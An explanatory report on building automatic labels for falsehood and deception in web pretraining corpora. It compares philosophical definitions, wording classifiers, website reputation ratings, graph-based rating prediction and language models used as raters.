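# Automatically labeling deception and falsehood in web-scale text

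## What would a deception label on web text record?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words, most of them from web pages. The documents used in this stage are called the pretraining corpus. Some of its pages contain false statements, and people wrote some of those pages to mislead. There are billions of pages, too many for people to read, so sorting them takes a labeler, an automatic system that marks text as false, deceptive or reliable.

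Developers want labels for deception and falsehood because a model that learns to imitate the web also learns its mistakes. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would repeat the claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) lists filtering the training corpus for truthfulness among the possible remedies. Developers could remove the labeled text, tag it or attribute it to its source, in the hope of making the model more honest. Honesty in the pretrained model also matters because later training often penalises a model for moving far from its pretrained state, which helps only if that state is worth preserving.

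### How a pretraining corpus is made

The Allen Institute for AI releases the data and code behind its Olmo models, and its report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a document count for each step of preparing that data. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the readable text and dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites. After they also dropped pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English, 38.8 billion documents remained.

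The developers then removed duplicates, which were common because crawlers visit the same site many times and sites copy one another. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. Deleting long passages that recurred across pages, such as standard headers and footers, left 9.7 billion. Finally, the developers used small classifiers to sort the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, which helped them decide what to discard and what to repeat.

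The classifier learned a narrow meaning of "quality" from examples, with answers to instructions, chat logs and plain-language explanations from Reddit labeled as good and ordinary web text as bad. A clear, well-organised page about a worthless cure could score high, and no step in the sequence checks whether a page is true. Other pipelines differ only a little in this respect. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compared their method with four well-known ones and judged that two (C4 and DCLM) leave out factual accuracy and two (FineWeb and Nemotron-CC) capture it partially.

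### Where a label can attach

A label can cover a whole website, a document, a passage or a single claim. Blocklists label whole websites. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removed spam and adult domains, which reduced 41.4 billion unique documents to 39.1 billion without assessing individual pages. Source ratings, which score the reliability of a whole website or publisher, also save the work of assessing each page. Both methods can mislabel a page that differs from the rest of its site.

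Corpus work usually labels whole documents, but those labels can draw on judgments about individual claims. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, count the incorrect factual claims in each document for part of a pool of 553 million. They then had an AI agent search for the best rule for selecting training text, and the error count was one of the features it could use. The two winning rules used properties such as length, variety of wording and predictability, but not the error count. This is weak evidence about the count's value, because only part of the pool had been counted. Still, the search scored rules by how well a small model trained on the selected text predicted text or did on standard tests, and a developer who selects on such scores alone can easily end up with no check on truth.

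*CORTEX* scores individual sentences as well as whole documents. Several large teacher models score a sample of text, and a much smaller student model learns to reproduce their scores. The student rates whole documents first, then rates the sentences in the documents that were kept and deletes the low-scoring sentences. The score combines factual accuracy with causal reasoning, expression and harmful content, so a low score doesn't show whether a sentence is false or just badly written.

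The most fine-grained label would apply to a single claim. In *Co-LMLM* (2026), a large model marked the exact words that state a fact in a small set of documents, and cheaper models trained on those marks then annotated an entire pretraining corpus. The marks are positions in the original text, so the annotator cannot change the wording. They show where a page makes a factual claim but not whether the claim is true, though a truth label could be attached to the same words.

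### Falsehoods, lies and deceptive text

A falsehood is a statement that does not match the facts, whatever its author believed. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what its author believed and intended. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to someone else, believing it to be false and intending that person to believe it. The audience can be the general public, so a magazine advertisement or a web page can be a lie.

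Under this definition, a lie can be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who wants to protect a comrade tells his interrogators that the man is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. An honest error, however, is not a lie. A politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, has not lied if there turn out to be none.

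Deceiving, unlike lying, does not require saying something the speaker believes to be false. The encyclopedia borrows an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a remark a palter. Strictly, Mary has deceived John only if he comes to believe something false. A labeler cannot observe what readers came to believe, so a workable definition for a corpus has to depend on the writer's purpose. Under that definition, text is deceptive if it is meant to cause a false belief, whether through false statements or through true ones chosen to mislead.

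Several philosophers reject the standard definition's requirement that a liar intend to deceive. Their example is a frightened witness who gives false testimony that nobody in court will believe. *Lying and Deception* grants in its abstract that they may be right, but suggests that the standard definition might still pick out the lies that chiefly interest philosophers. The dispute matters little for labeling web text, because the pages that worry developers are meant to convince readers.

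Indifference to truth matters more. Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* describes a speaker who is neither honest nor lying, because he does not care which of his statements are true. *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025) quotes Frankfurt's line that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". A site that publishes whatever health advice attracts clicks fits this description. Its owner does not believe the advice is false, so he is not lying under the traditional definition. But under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, which the encyclopedia reports, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe something false that he does not himself believe to be true. If Michael persuades Gertrude that a bridge is safe, having no idea whether it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. By that standard, the site's owner deceives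 readers whenever the advice is wrong and they believe it.

### One false claim in six documents

Suppose the false claim "silver drops cure diabetes" appears word for word in six documents. Each label below applies to a whole document.

| Document | Does the author assert the claim? | Falsehood | Lie | Deceptive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page by a seller who knows the drops do nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
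| Forum post by a sincere believer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Newspaper report quoting the seller | No | No | No | No |
| Article debunking the claim | No, it denies it | No | No | No |
| Novel in which a quack says it | No | No | No | No |
| Joke about miracle cures | No | No | No | No |

Only the seller and the believer use the sentence to assert what it says. The newspaper and the debunker mention it, meaning that they report or discuss the words, and what they assert themselves ("the seller claims that...") is true. The novelist and the joker don't intend anyone to believe it. These verdicts assume the ordinary case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a novelist who wanted readers to take the story for disguised fact would be lying under the traditional definition, and that a con artist can deceive with a joke.

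The label "false" is correct for the claim in all six documents, but wrong for four of the documents if it is applied to each as a whole. Those errors would be serious because a developer has good reason to keep the mislabeled text. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping information about a widespread scam, with suitable context, while cutting extensive repetition of the scam itself. The newspaper report and the debunking provide that context.

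The believer who wrote the forum post may have copied the seller's product page word for word. The two pages would then be equally false, but only the seller would be lying, and no one could tell the lie from the honest mistake by reading the text. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) therefore defines deception as a mismatch between what authors claim and what they believe, regardless of whether the claim is accurate. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024) gives the example of someone who sincerely argues that the Earth is flat, and so is not deceiving anyone. By contrast, someone who privately rejects the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, but affirms it to seem informed, is deceiving people.

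Truth, then, depends on the world, and deception depends on the author's state of mind. A web page shows neither directly.

The evidence needed to judge whether a claim is true is missing from the page, but it at least exists in public, in trials of the drops, medical reference works and other pages. Evans and colleagues preferred to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because a checker can compare a statement with the world without settling what the speaker believes. They also conceded that society often does not know what is false, so they framed their standard around statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. A falsehood label on web text can likewise record only that a statement is unacceptably likely to be false.

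Evidence of deception is mostly private. Human readers are poor judges of it because they tend to assume that others are honest, so researchers get labels in other ways. For the DeFaBel corpus of 1,031 German texts, participants wrote persuasive arguments for given statements and then disclosed whether they believed the statements. Another collection contains testimony from public trials, labelled according to the evidence and the verdict. Neither method would work for most web text, because writers seldom admit that they disbelieve what they wrote and courts rule on very few of them.

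*Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) points out that fact-checking datasets typically ignore what the author believed, and that deception datasets typically ignore whether the statements were true. A labeler trained on only one kind of dataset doesn't learn the distinction the other kind records. Which kind a developer needs depends on the aim. To keep a model from absorbing wrong medical facts, it makes sense to mark both the seller's page and the believer's post. If the worry is that the model will learn to mislead people for gain, the page that matters is the seller's, which is also harder to identify.

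### Measures of error and agreement

Four measures describe how well a labeler finds deceptive documents. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, 100 deceptive and 900 acceptable, and the labeler flags 80 of the deceptive documents and 45 of the acceptable ones.

- Prevalence is the share of all documents that are deceptive: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of deceptive documents that the labeler flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
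- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable documents that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are deceptive: 80 of 125, or 64%.

Precision falls as deceptive documents become rarer, even if the labeler itself stays the same.

All of these figures depend on what counts as a correct answer. A crude labeler that searches for the sentence about silver drops would flag all six documents above. Scored as a detector of deceptive text, it has a recall of 100%, a false positive rate of 100% and a precision of one in six. A flawless detector of asserted falsehoods would flag only the seller and the believer. Scored for deception, it also has a recall of 100%, with a false positive rate of 20% and a precision of 50%, even though it labeled every document correctly for falsehood.

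Correct answers usually come from annotators, and kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. If two people each mark 20 of 100 documents as deceptive, they would agree on 68 by chance. If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A high kappa does not establish that the labels are right, since two annotators who share a misconception will agree about it.

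*MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims in language model output, uses kappa to measure how well human annotators agree with one another and with two OpenAI models on whether claims are factual. The humans checked roughly 350 claims an hour. If each of the 9.7 billion documents left in the Olmo 3 web pool contained one claim, checking them at that speed would take about 28 million hours.

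## Does the wording of a text reveal that it is deceptive?

A classifier that looks only at wording could label the Olmo 3 web pool far faster than human checkers. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) timed a simple one at about 3,000 news articles a second on a single processor. At that speed, the pool's 9.7 billion documents would take about 37 days. The labels would be useful only if deceptive writers choose detectably different words.

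### How a wording classifier works

Developers start with texts already labeled deceptive or truthful and convert each into numbers called features. The simplest features are counts of words and two-word phrases. Others are counts of words in a category, such as pronouns or emotion words. Newer classifiers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained language model produces to represent words in context.

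Training then sets a weight for each feature. In logistic regression, a common method, the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). It flags the text if the probability exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but lowers recall. Developers measure accuracy on labeled texts kept out of training.

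The classifier has no information about the facts or the author, so it would give the same score to the silver-drop seller's page and the believer's copy of it. It can separate lies from honest mistakes only if liars tend to write differently from people who are honestly mistaken.

### The proposed cues and their size

Psychologists have several reasons to expect lies to be worded differently from truthful accounts. Inventing a story takes effort, so lies should be shorter and simpler. Liars may want to distance themselves from what they say, so they would use "I" less and "they" more. They have no memories of a made-up event to draw on, so they should give fewer details of sights, sounds, times and places. Guilt or fear might add negative emotion words, and a lack of conviction might add hedges such as "perhaps".

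*Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) pooled 44 studies that used computer programs to count linguistic cues to deception. Each number in the table is an effect size, the difference between the average lie and the average truthful account in standard deviations (a measure of how much accounts vary).

| Cue | Expected in lies | Pooled result for lies |
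|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Fewer | Fewer (0.24) |
| Variety of content words | Less | Less (0.48) |
| "But", "except", "without" | Fewer | Fewer (0.24) |
| First-person pronouns | Fewer | Fewer (0.14, without one outlier) |
| Second- and third-person pronouns | More | More (0.10) |
| Anger words | More | More (0.27) |
| Anxiety and sadness words | More | No reliable difference |
| Time and place words | Fewer | No reliable difference |
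| Hedges | More | Fewer (0.13) |

These gaps are small. Suppose half of a set of texts are lies, and a cue follows a bell curve of the same width in lies and truths. The best single cut-off would sort 55% of the texts correctly with an effect size of 0.24 and 59% with an effect size of 0.48, compared with 50% for guessing. Human judges do no better. Hauch cites an average accuracy of 54% across more than 24,000 judgments.

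A classifier can combine many weak cues, but that helps only if each cue is related to deception in a consistent way. In the pooled studies, liars used "I" and "me" less than truth-tellers when describing negative events, and more when describing neutral ones. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) compared 14 English deception datasets and found no cue that was consistent across them. In eight of the datasets, "I" was associated with deception, the opposite of the prediction. Cues can also differ between handwritten and typed text, and most web text is typed. The difference in length between deceptive and truthful accounts was 0.33 in handwritten accounts but only 0.10 in typed ones, possibly because people edit as they type.

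### From hotel reviews to other topics

A classifier can find its own cues instead of relying on those from psychologists. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 online workers a dollar each to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing fake review. They compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. Their best classifier combined counts of words and phrases with a psychological dictionary that sorts nearly 4,500 keywords into 80 categories. It was nearly 90% accurate. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were 53% to 62% accurate.

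Li, Ott and colleagues then trained a classifier on the Chicago hotel reviews and tested it on other reviews (*Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, 2014). It was 80% accurate on reviews of New York hotels and 78.5% on Chicago restaurants, but only 55% on doctors.

The researchers also asked hotel employees to write fakes. In the earlier study, truthful reviewers had given more spatial details, using words such as "bathroom" and "location". This difference did not hold for fakes by employees, who know the building. A classifier also distinguished the employees' fakes from the paid workers' fakes with 76% accuracy, close to its 82% accuracy in distinguishing the workers' fakes from real customers' reviews. Employees and paid workers were both lying, so some of the apparent success at detecting lies may come from telling groups of writers apart.

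Velutharambath and colleagues removed that difference in two later versions of their DeFaBel corpus, one German and one English. Each participant committed to a belief and then wrote one argument for it and one against it, so the same people produced the truthful and the deceptive texts. None of the usual cues correlated significantly with deception. The team scored classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers that scored 0.7 to 0.8 on an older collection of opinions about topics such as abortion scored around 0.5, chance level, on DeFaBel.

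Prompting language models, including GPT-4o, did not help much. With a simple prompt, they called most texts truthful, and their explanations often cited factual correctness despite the prompt's instruction to put intent first. Models have become far more capable since that 2025 study, but this helps only if the text contains some trace of what the writer believed. The participants had little to lose, however, and people with more at stake might leave clearer traces.

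### News labeled by publisher

Researchers can collect far more fake-news articles by labeling each article according to its publisher. The widely used ISOT corpus combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it.

Verma examined what the classifiers had learned. The word "(Reuters)" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a classifier could score almost perfectly by looking for it. Real and fake articles had no topic labels in common, and a classifier given only the topic field classified every article correctly. Dates could also identify 2,926 fake articles that fell outside the period the real ones covered.

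Cleaning the data made little difference. After Verma removed the topic field, the agency's name and duplicate articles, F1 fell from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words as well still left an F1 of 0.926. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to the flagged sites. These words reflect the habits of news agencies and web publishers and have no bearing on whether a story is true. Classifiers that score web pages for quality can also pick up style.

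Next, Verma trained classifiers on some topics and tested them on others. The F1 of the best simple classifier fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Much of that drop occurred because only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% before. With the share of fakes held constant, F1 was 0.94. DistilBERT, a larger neural model, did better on familiar topics but much worse on new ones, where it flagged almost everything as fake. Its F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.26, or to 0.69 with the share held constant. It still scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics, so a developer who tested it only on those would not have noticed the problem.

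The hardest test used LIAR, a dataset of short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had graded on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Verma counted the lowest three grades as fake. Given one fake and one real statement at random, the classifiers rated the fake one more likely to be fake only 54% to 57% of the time. Calling every statement real would have been more accurate than any of the classifiers. The change of format may explain part of this failure, since LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles average 415.

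Verma traces the problem to the training data. In ISOT, no publisher has articles under both labels, so a rule that recognises publishers fits the labels as well as one that recognises falsehood, and is easier to learn. A larger model would still learn the publisher rule, just more precisely. One remedy is to give less weight to training examples that reflect the habits of a particular domain. Gong, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* that this improved detection on unfamiliar news domains. Their method also uses data on how a story spreads through social media, which the text of a web page does not contain.

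### When a model writes both versions

Language models remove even the publisher's style as a clue. Someone can ask a model for an accurate article about silver drops, then for the same article with the trial results reversed. Both will have the same tone, sentence length and vocabulary. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, might show that a machine wrote both articles, but not which one is false. Verma cites work by Schuster and colleagues, who found that style-based detectors got sharply worse once a text's origin no longer indicated whether it was true.

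A capable language model can use its knowledge of the subject as well as the style of the text. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tests detectors on fake news produced with AI. The two best, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, were more accurate on stories about AI and technology than on stories about COVID-19 and public health. The paper's explanation is that the models had seen more about technology in training. If that is right, they were partly checking the content, which a classifier trained only on style cannot do.

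### Where labels of intent come from

Better training data would need reliable labels for intent, and researchers have obtained these in several ways.

| Source of the label | Example | Available for ordinary web pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to lie | Paid workers' hotel reviews | No |
| Writers' own reports | DeFaBel; players' messages in the game Diplomacy | Almost never |
| Rules of a game | Secret roles in the online game Mafia | No |
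| Exposed fraud | Court testimony; fraudulent financial statements | For a few pages |
| Traced campaigns | Reviews linked to adverts for fake-review work | For some reviews |
| Annotators' guesses | Students judging hotel reviews | Yes, but barely better than chance |

People who lie on instruction may differ from real deceivers, who have more practice and more to gain. Annotators can guess whether any page is deceptive, but the three students who judged hotel reviews agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.11), and one labeled fewer than 12% of the reviews deceptive when half were. Selecting deceptive texts by their wording doesn't work either, because a classifier trained on them would learn the selection rule.

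Exposed fraud is the most realistic source of deceptive text, but its cues are inconsistent. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes a comparison of truthful and fraudulent statements by company executives. Deception correlated with words expressing certainty among chief financial officers, but with words expressing hesitation among chief executives. Because exposed frauds are only the ones that were caught, a classifier trained on them may also miss more skilful deception.

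### Narrow genres

The case for wording classifiers is stronger when developers train one for each genre instead of a general lie detector. Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on doctor reviews was 74.5% accurate on them, compared with 55% for the one trained on hotel reviews. With suitable training data, a classifier could tell even the hotel employees' fakes from customers' reviews with 80% accuracy.

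These tests contained a much higher proportion of fakes than a review site might. Velutharambath and Klinger describe one collection of more than 100,000 online reviews, of which 14% were deceptive. On that collection, a classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of about 60%. That could be good enough for filtering reviews out of a corpus, if the developer can accept losing some genuine ones too.

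The same approach may help identify phishing messages and scam pages, which tend to share vocabulary because they have to ask for something, such as a password or an advance payment. But the accuracy figures for reviews do not carry over to them. A careful phishing message copies a real bank's wording and may differ only in where its link leads, and the bank's own warning to customers may quote that message in full.

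## How much can the reputation of a website tell about its pages?

A scam page can copy all of a bank's wording, but it has a different web address. Source ratings use this kind of information by giving each page its site's score. This works only if some sites publish falsehoods much more often than others and someone has rated the sites in the corpus.

### How raters score a site

According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, the company's journalists check a news or information site against nine criteria and add up the points to get a score from 0 to 100.

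| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 |
| Regular, open correction of errors | 12.5 |
| Clear line between news and opinion | 12.5 |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clear labels on advertising | 7.5 |
| Names of those in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
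| Names of authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site passes or fails each criterion. If an analyst expects a site to fail one, the company asks the publisher for comment, and senior editors review the result before publication. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable.

Truthfulness carries less weight in the total than a developer might expect. A site that fails only the first criterion keeps 78 points and counts as "generally credible". NewsGuard can also fail the site on the second criterion for the same reason, but that still leaves exactly 60 points, just enough for the same rating. Such a site would probably lose more points for not correcting its errors. A site that publishes nothing false can also be rated unreliable. If it is anonymous, mixes news with opinion and never issues corrections, it loses 42.5 points and ends up at 57.5.

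Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, uses a different formula to score factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Failed fact-checks from the past five years make up 40% of the score, sourcing 25%, transparency 25% and one-sidedness 10%. A site with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 would get 0.4 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.45, which counts as "mixed". Reviewers look at ten or more headlines and at least five full stories. The fact-check mark depends on the number of errors, not their frequency, so ten uncorrected failures earn the worst mark whether the site has published a hundred articles or a million.

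Media Bias/Fact Check also gives each site a credibility rating, which adds points for political balance, traffic and age. A site with a "mixed" factual record gets only one of the four points available for facts. If it is also centrist, popular and more than ten years old, it gets six more, for a total of seven, and six is enough for "high credibility". The factual score is therefore a better source of labels for falsehood.

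### How far raters agree

Different raters usually agree on which sites are reliable. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media Sharing by Political Elites*, merged nine lists from fact-checkers and journalists, including Media Bias/Fact Check's, and compared the result with NewsGuard's ratings. For the 1,677 sites in both, agreement on whether a site was reliable or unreliable had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 (alpha is related to kappa and is read the same way). Clear cases are easier still. According to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, NewsGuard rated 88% of the sites on one list of fake-news publishers as unreliable, and 99% of the sites on a list of mainstream news outlets as reliable.

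Agreement is weaker on finer scores. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. The progressive news site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from the rating company Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from a panel of professional fact-checkers. A cut-off of 0.60 would reject 80% of the sites the panel rated but only 29% of those Ad Fontes Media rated, partly because the two rated different sites.

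Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 sites, a collection known as the Domain Quality Ratings. Five of the six sources had together supplied only about 29% of the scores needed for each to cover every site, so the researchers estimated the rest from the existing scores. The sixth, the Iffy index, lists only unreliable sites, and the researchers treated every site missing from it as reliable. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com received a perfect mark for that source, although the fact-checkers had scored it 0. The final score is the weighted mix of ratings that captures the most variation between sites, about 68%.

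Turning a rater's verdict into a number also takes some guesswork. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, another combined set, draws in part on the magazine Courrier International, which describes its sources in words. An analyst converted these descriptions into scores and gave 0.75 to any source whose description did not mention credibility, reasoning that the magazine mostly uses reliable media.

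### How much of the web they cover

Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* listed 9,850 active sources in July 2026. NewsGuard advertises ratings of more than 35,000 sources, which it says account for over 95% of engagement. Engagement measures what people read and share, but a crawler also collects pages that hardly anyone visits.

Coverage falls quickly outside the popular sites. Lasser and colleagues found that NewsGuard's ratings in March 2022 covered 50.5% of the links that members of the US Congress had posted on Twitter, excluding links to social media and search engines. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratings covered only 16% of posts with links on that social network in early 2024. *The Role of Search Engines* (Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues, 2025) used search results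 on LGBTIQ+ topics in Britain, France and Germany. NewsGuard had data on 36% to 40% of the results, but on only 10% to 12% of the different sites in those results.

A web crawl contains far more sites than any of these samples. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) built monthly maps of the web from Common Crawl, the archive that also supplied Olmo 3's web pages. Each map for the last three months of 2024 contains between 45 and 51 million sites, not counting those with fewer than three links to or from other sites. The Domain Quality Ratings would cover about one in 4,000 of these sites. NewsGuard's 35,000 sources would cover fewer than one in 1,200, even if every source were a website on the map.

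Ratings should cover a larger share of pages than of sites, since rated sites tend to be large. In the search study, about a tenth of the sites supplied more than a third of the results. But raters concentrate on news and information sites, so they are unlikely to have rated a shop that sells silver drops or a forum where someone who believes in them recommends them.

### Predicting ratings for the remaining sites

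Kondrup and colleagues tried to predict ratings for sites that no expert had assessed, using the text on each site and the links between it and other sites.

They first turned each month's crawl into a graph in which each point is a site and each connection is a hyperlink between sites. The graph for December 2024 has 45 million sites and about a billion links. They then took six documents of varying length from each site and converted the text into embeddings, the lists of numbers that wording classifiers also use.

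A graph neural network processed the links, starting with a list of random numbers for each site. In each round, it updates a site's list by mixing in the linked sites' lists, using weights that it learns in training. After three rounds, the list reflects sites up to three links away. To limit computation, the researchers sampled 30 neighbours per site at each step. Three rounds gave smaller errors than one, so a site's more distant connections also carry information about its rating.

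Finally, the researchers joined each site's two lists, one from the text and one from the links, and used a small neural network to convert them into a predicted score between 0 and 1. They trained the network on 60% of the sites in the Domain Quality Ratings, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. In a second task, the output was either "reliable" or "unreliable".

The table shows the best December results for each kind of evidence. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted score and the experts' score, so lower is better.

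| Method | Mean absolute error | Accuracy on reliable/unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every site | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, given only the domain name | 0.162 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 | 54.4% |
| An earlier method that uses link statistics | 0.145 | 56.0% |
| Links only | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text only | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Text and links, averaged over three months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

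The best model's error of 0.107 is about a third smaller than that of a constant guess, but still large enough to matter for individual sites. It is nearly as large as the gap between *The Guardian* (0.75) and the *Chicago Tribune* (0.87). The model's worst error was 0.515, larger than the gap between Reuters (1.00) and Fox News (0.53).

The test also covers only sites that experts chose to rate. A model that works on news publishers may do worse on shops, hobby blogs and company pages, which look different and attract different links, so its accuracy on most of the 45 million sites is unknown.

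### What the 85% accuracy measures

The accuracy figures in the last column come from a different set of labels. Kondrup and colleagues merged eight datasets into a list of 662,575 sites marked reliable or unreliable. Before they removed duplicates, about 94% of the entries came from datasets for detecting phishing sites, another 5% from a list of sites that spread malware, and only 0.7% from lists of misinformation sites. The rest came from Wikipedia's lists of reliable and unreliable sources.

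In a phishing dataset, a site is "reliable" if it is not a phishing site. The silver-drop seller's shop would count as reliable if it is a real shop. If the test set has the same mix of sites as the full list, a classifier could mislabel every misinformation site and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The researchers also trained a simpler version of the model on one type of label at a time and tested it on the full mixture. Trained on phishing labels alone, it was 76.4% accurate, close to the 77.4% it reached with all the labels. Trained on misinformation labels alone, it was 47.1% accurate, which is worse than always giving the more common answer. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.32, which is what a classifier with that accuracy would get by putting every site in the same class.

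This shows that what a model learns from misinformation sites does not help it recognise phishing sites. It does not show that the model is bad at recognising misinformation sites, because hardly any of the test sites were of that kind. The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would find sites that publish falsehoods. The mean absolute error of 0.107 is better evidence, because it comes from expert ratings of news sites.

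Links also go out of date quickly. Only 19% of the links on the three monthly maps appeared in all three months. A model that used links alone, trained on October's data, was 73.0% accurate on October's sites but only 47.5% accurate on November's. When text was included, accuracy barely changed (81.4% in October and 81.2% in November). Rating sites from links alone would require retraining the model for each crawl, and Olmo 3's web data came from 104 crawls.

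### Language models as raters

A developer could ask a language model to rate websites, since pretraining data contain plenty of discussion of well-known publishers, but GPT-5-mini did this badly in the CrediBench tests. In one batch of queries, it gave no rating for 19% of the sites, usually because it lacked information about them. Web search reduced that share to 5.6% but hardly improved the ratings.

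Models do better on established news outlets when they can see some of the content. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the home-page text of 2,302 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining the word. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considered unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also rated 33% of the outlets NewsGuard considered reliable as unreliable. The later journal version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), covers six models and 2,286 outlets. In that version, GPT-4o mini made this error on 32% of the reliable outlets and Llama 4 Maverick on 35%, while the other four models made it on substantially fewer.

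Nearly half of the outlets in that sample were unreliable. If only one in ten were, a model with 97% recall and a 32% false positive rate would be right about only 25% of the outlets it flagged as unreliable. Some of the disagreement may come from missing information, because a home page seldom shows whether a publisher corrects its errors.

Loru and colleagues also repeated the test giving the models only the web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could evidently produce most of their ratings from what they had learned about the outlets in training. This makes them less useful for a web corpus, where the sites that most need a rating are the obscure ones that experts have not rated.

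The errors also had a political pattern. The researchers repeatedly drew equal samples of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than the others. Differences in quality cannot easily explain this, because all of these outlets had passed NewsGuard's test, though the right-leaning ones might have passed by smaller margins. When the models listed the words on a home page that led them to rate an outlet unreliable, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" came up often. Loru and colleagues suggest that extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training data, so the models confuse ordinary conservative journalism with conspiracy sites. A developer who filtered a corpus with the models' ratings would remove acceptable right-leaning journalism at a higher rate than other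 acceptable journalism.

Expert ratings are uneven across the political spectrum too. Media Bias/Fact Check gives its low credibility rating to 1,231 right-leaning sources and 527 left-leaning ones. It attributes the gap to which sites people submit for review and to networks of more than 1,000 politically connected sites that often imitate local news. People also disagree about who should be trusted to make such ratings.

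In another test, Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate sites from their names. The models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.50 with the experts' ratings and 0.79 with one another, according to *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026). Since the models agreed with one another more than with the experts, averaging several of them would probably leave many of their errors in place. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Even Eldifrawi and colleagues, who published their own test in July 2026, used Llama 3.3, which came out in 2024. A newer model may know more about minor publishers and may judge a home page better. But it could still have a political skew from its training data, and it cannot use reputation to rate a site that has none.

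### Where one score per site goes wrong

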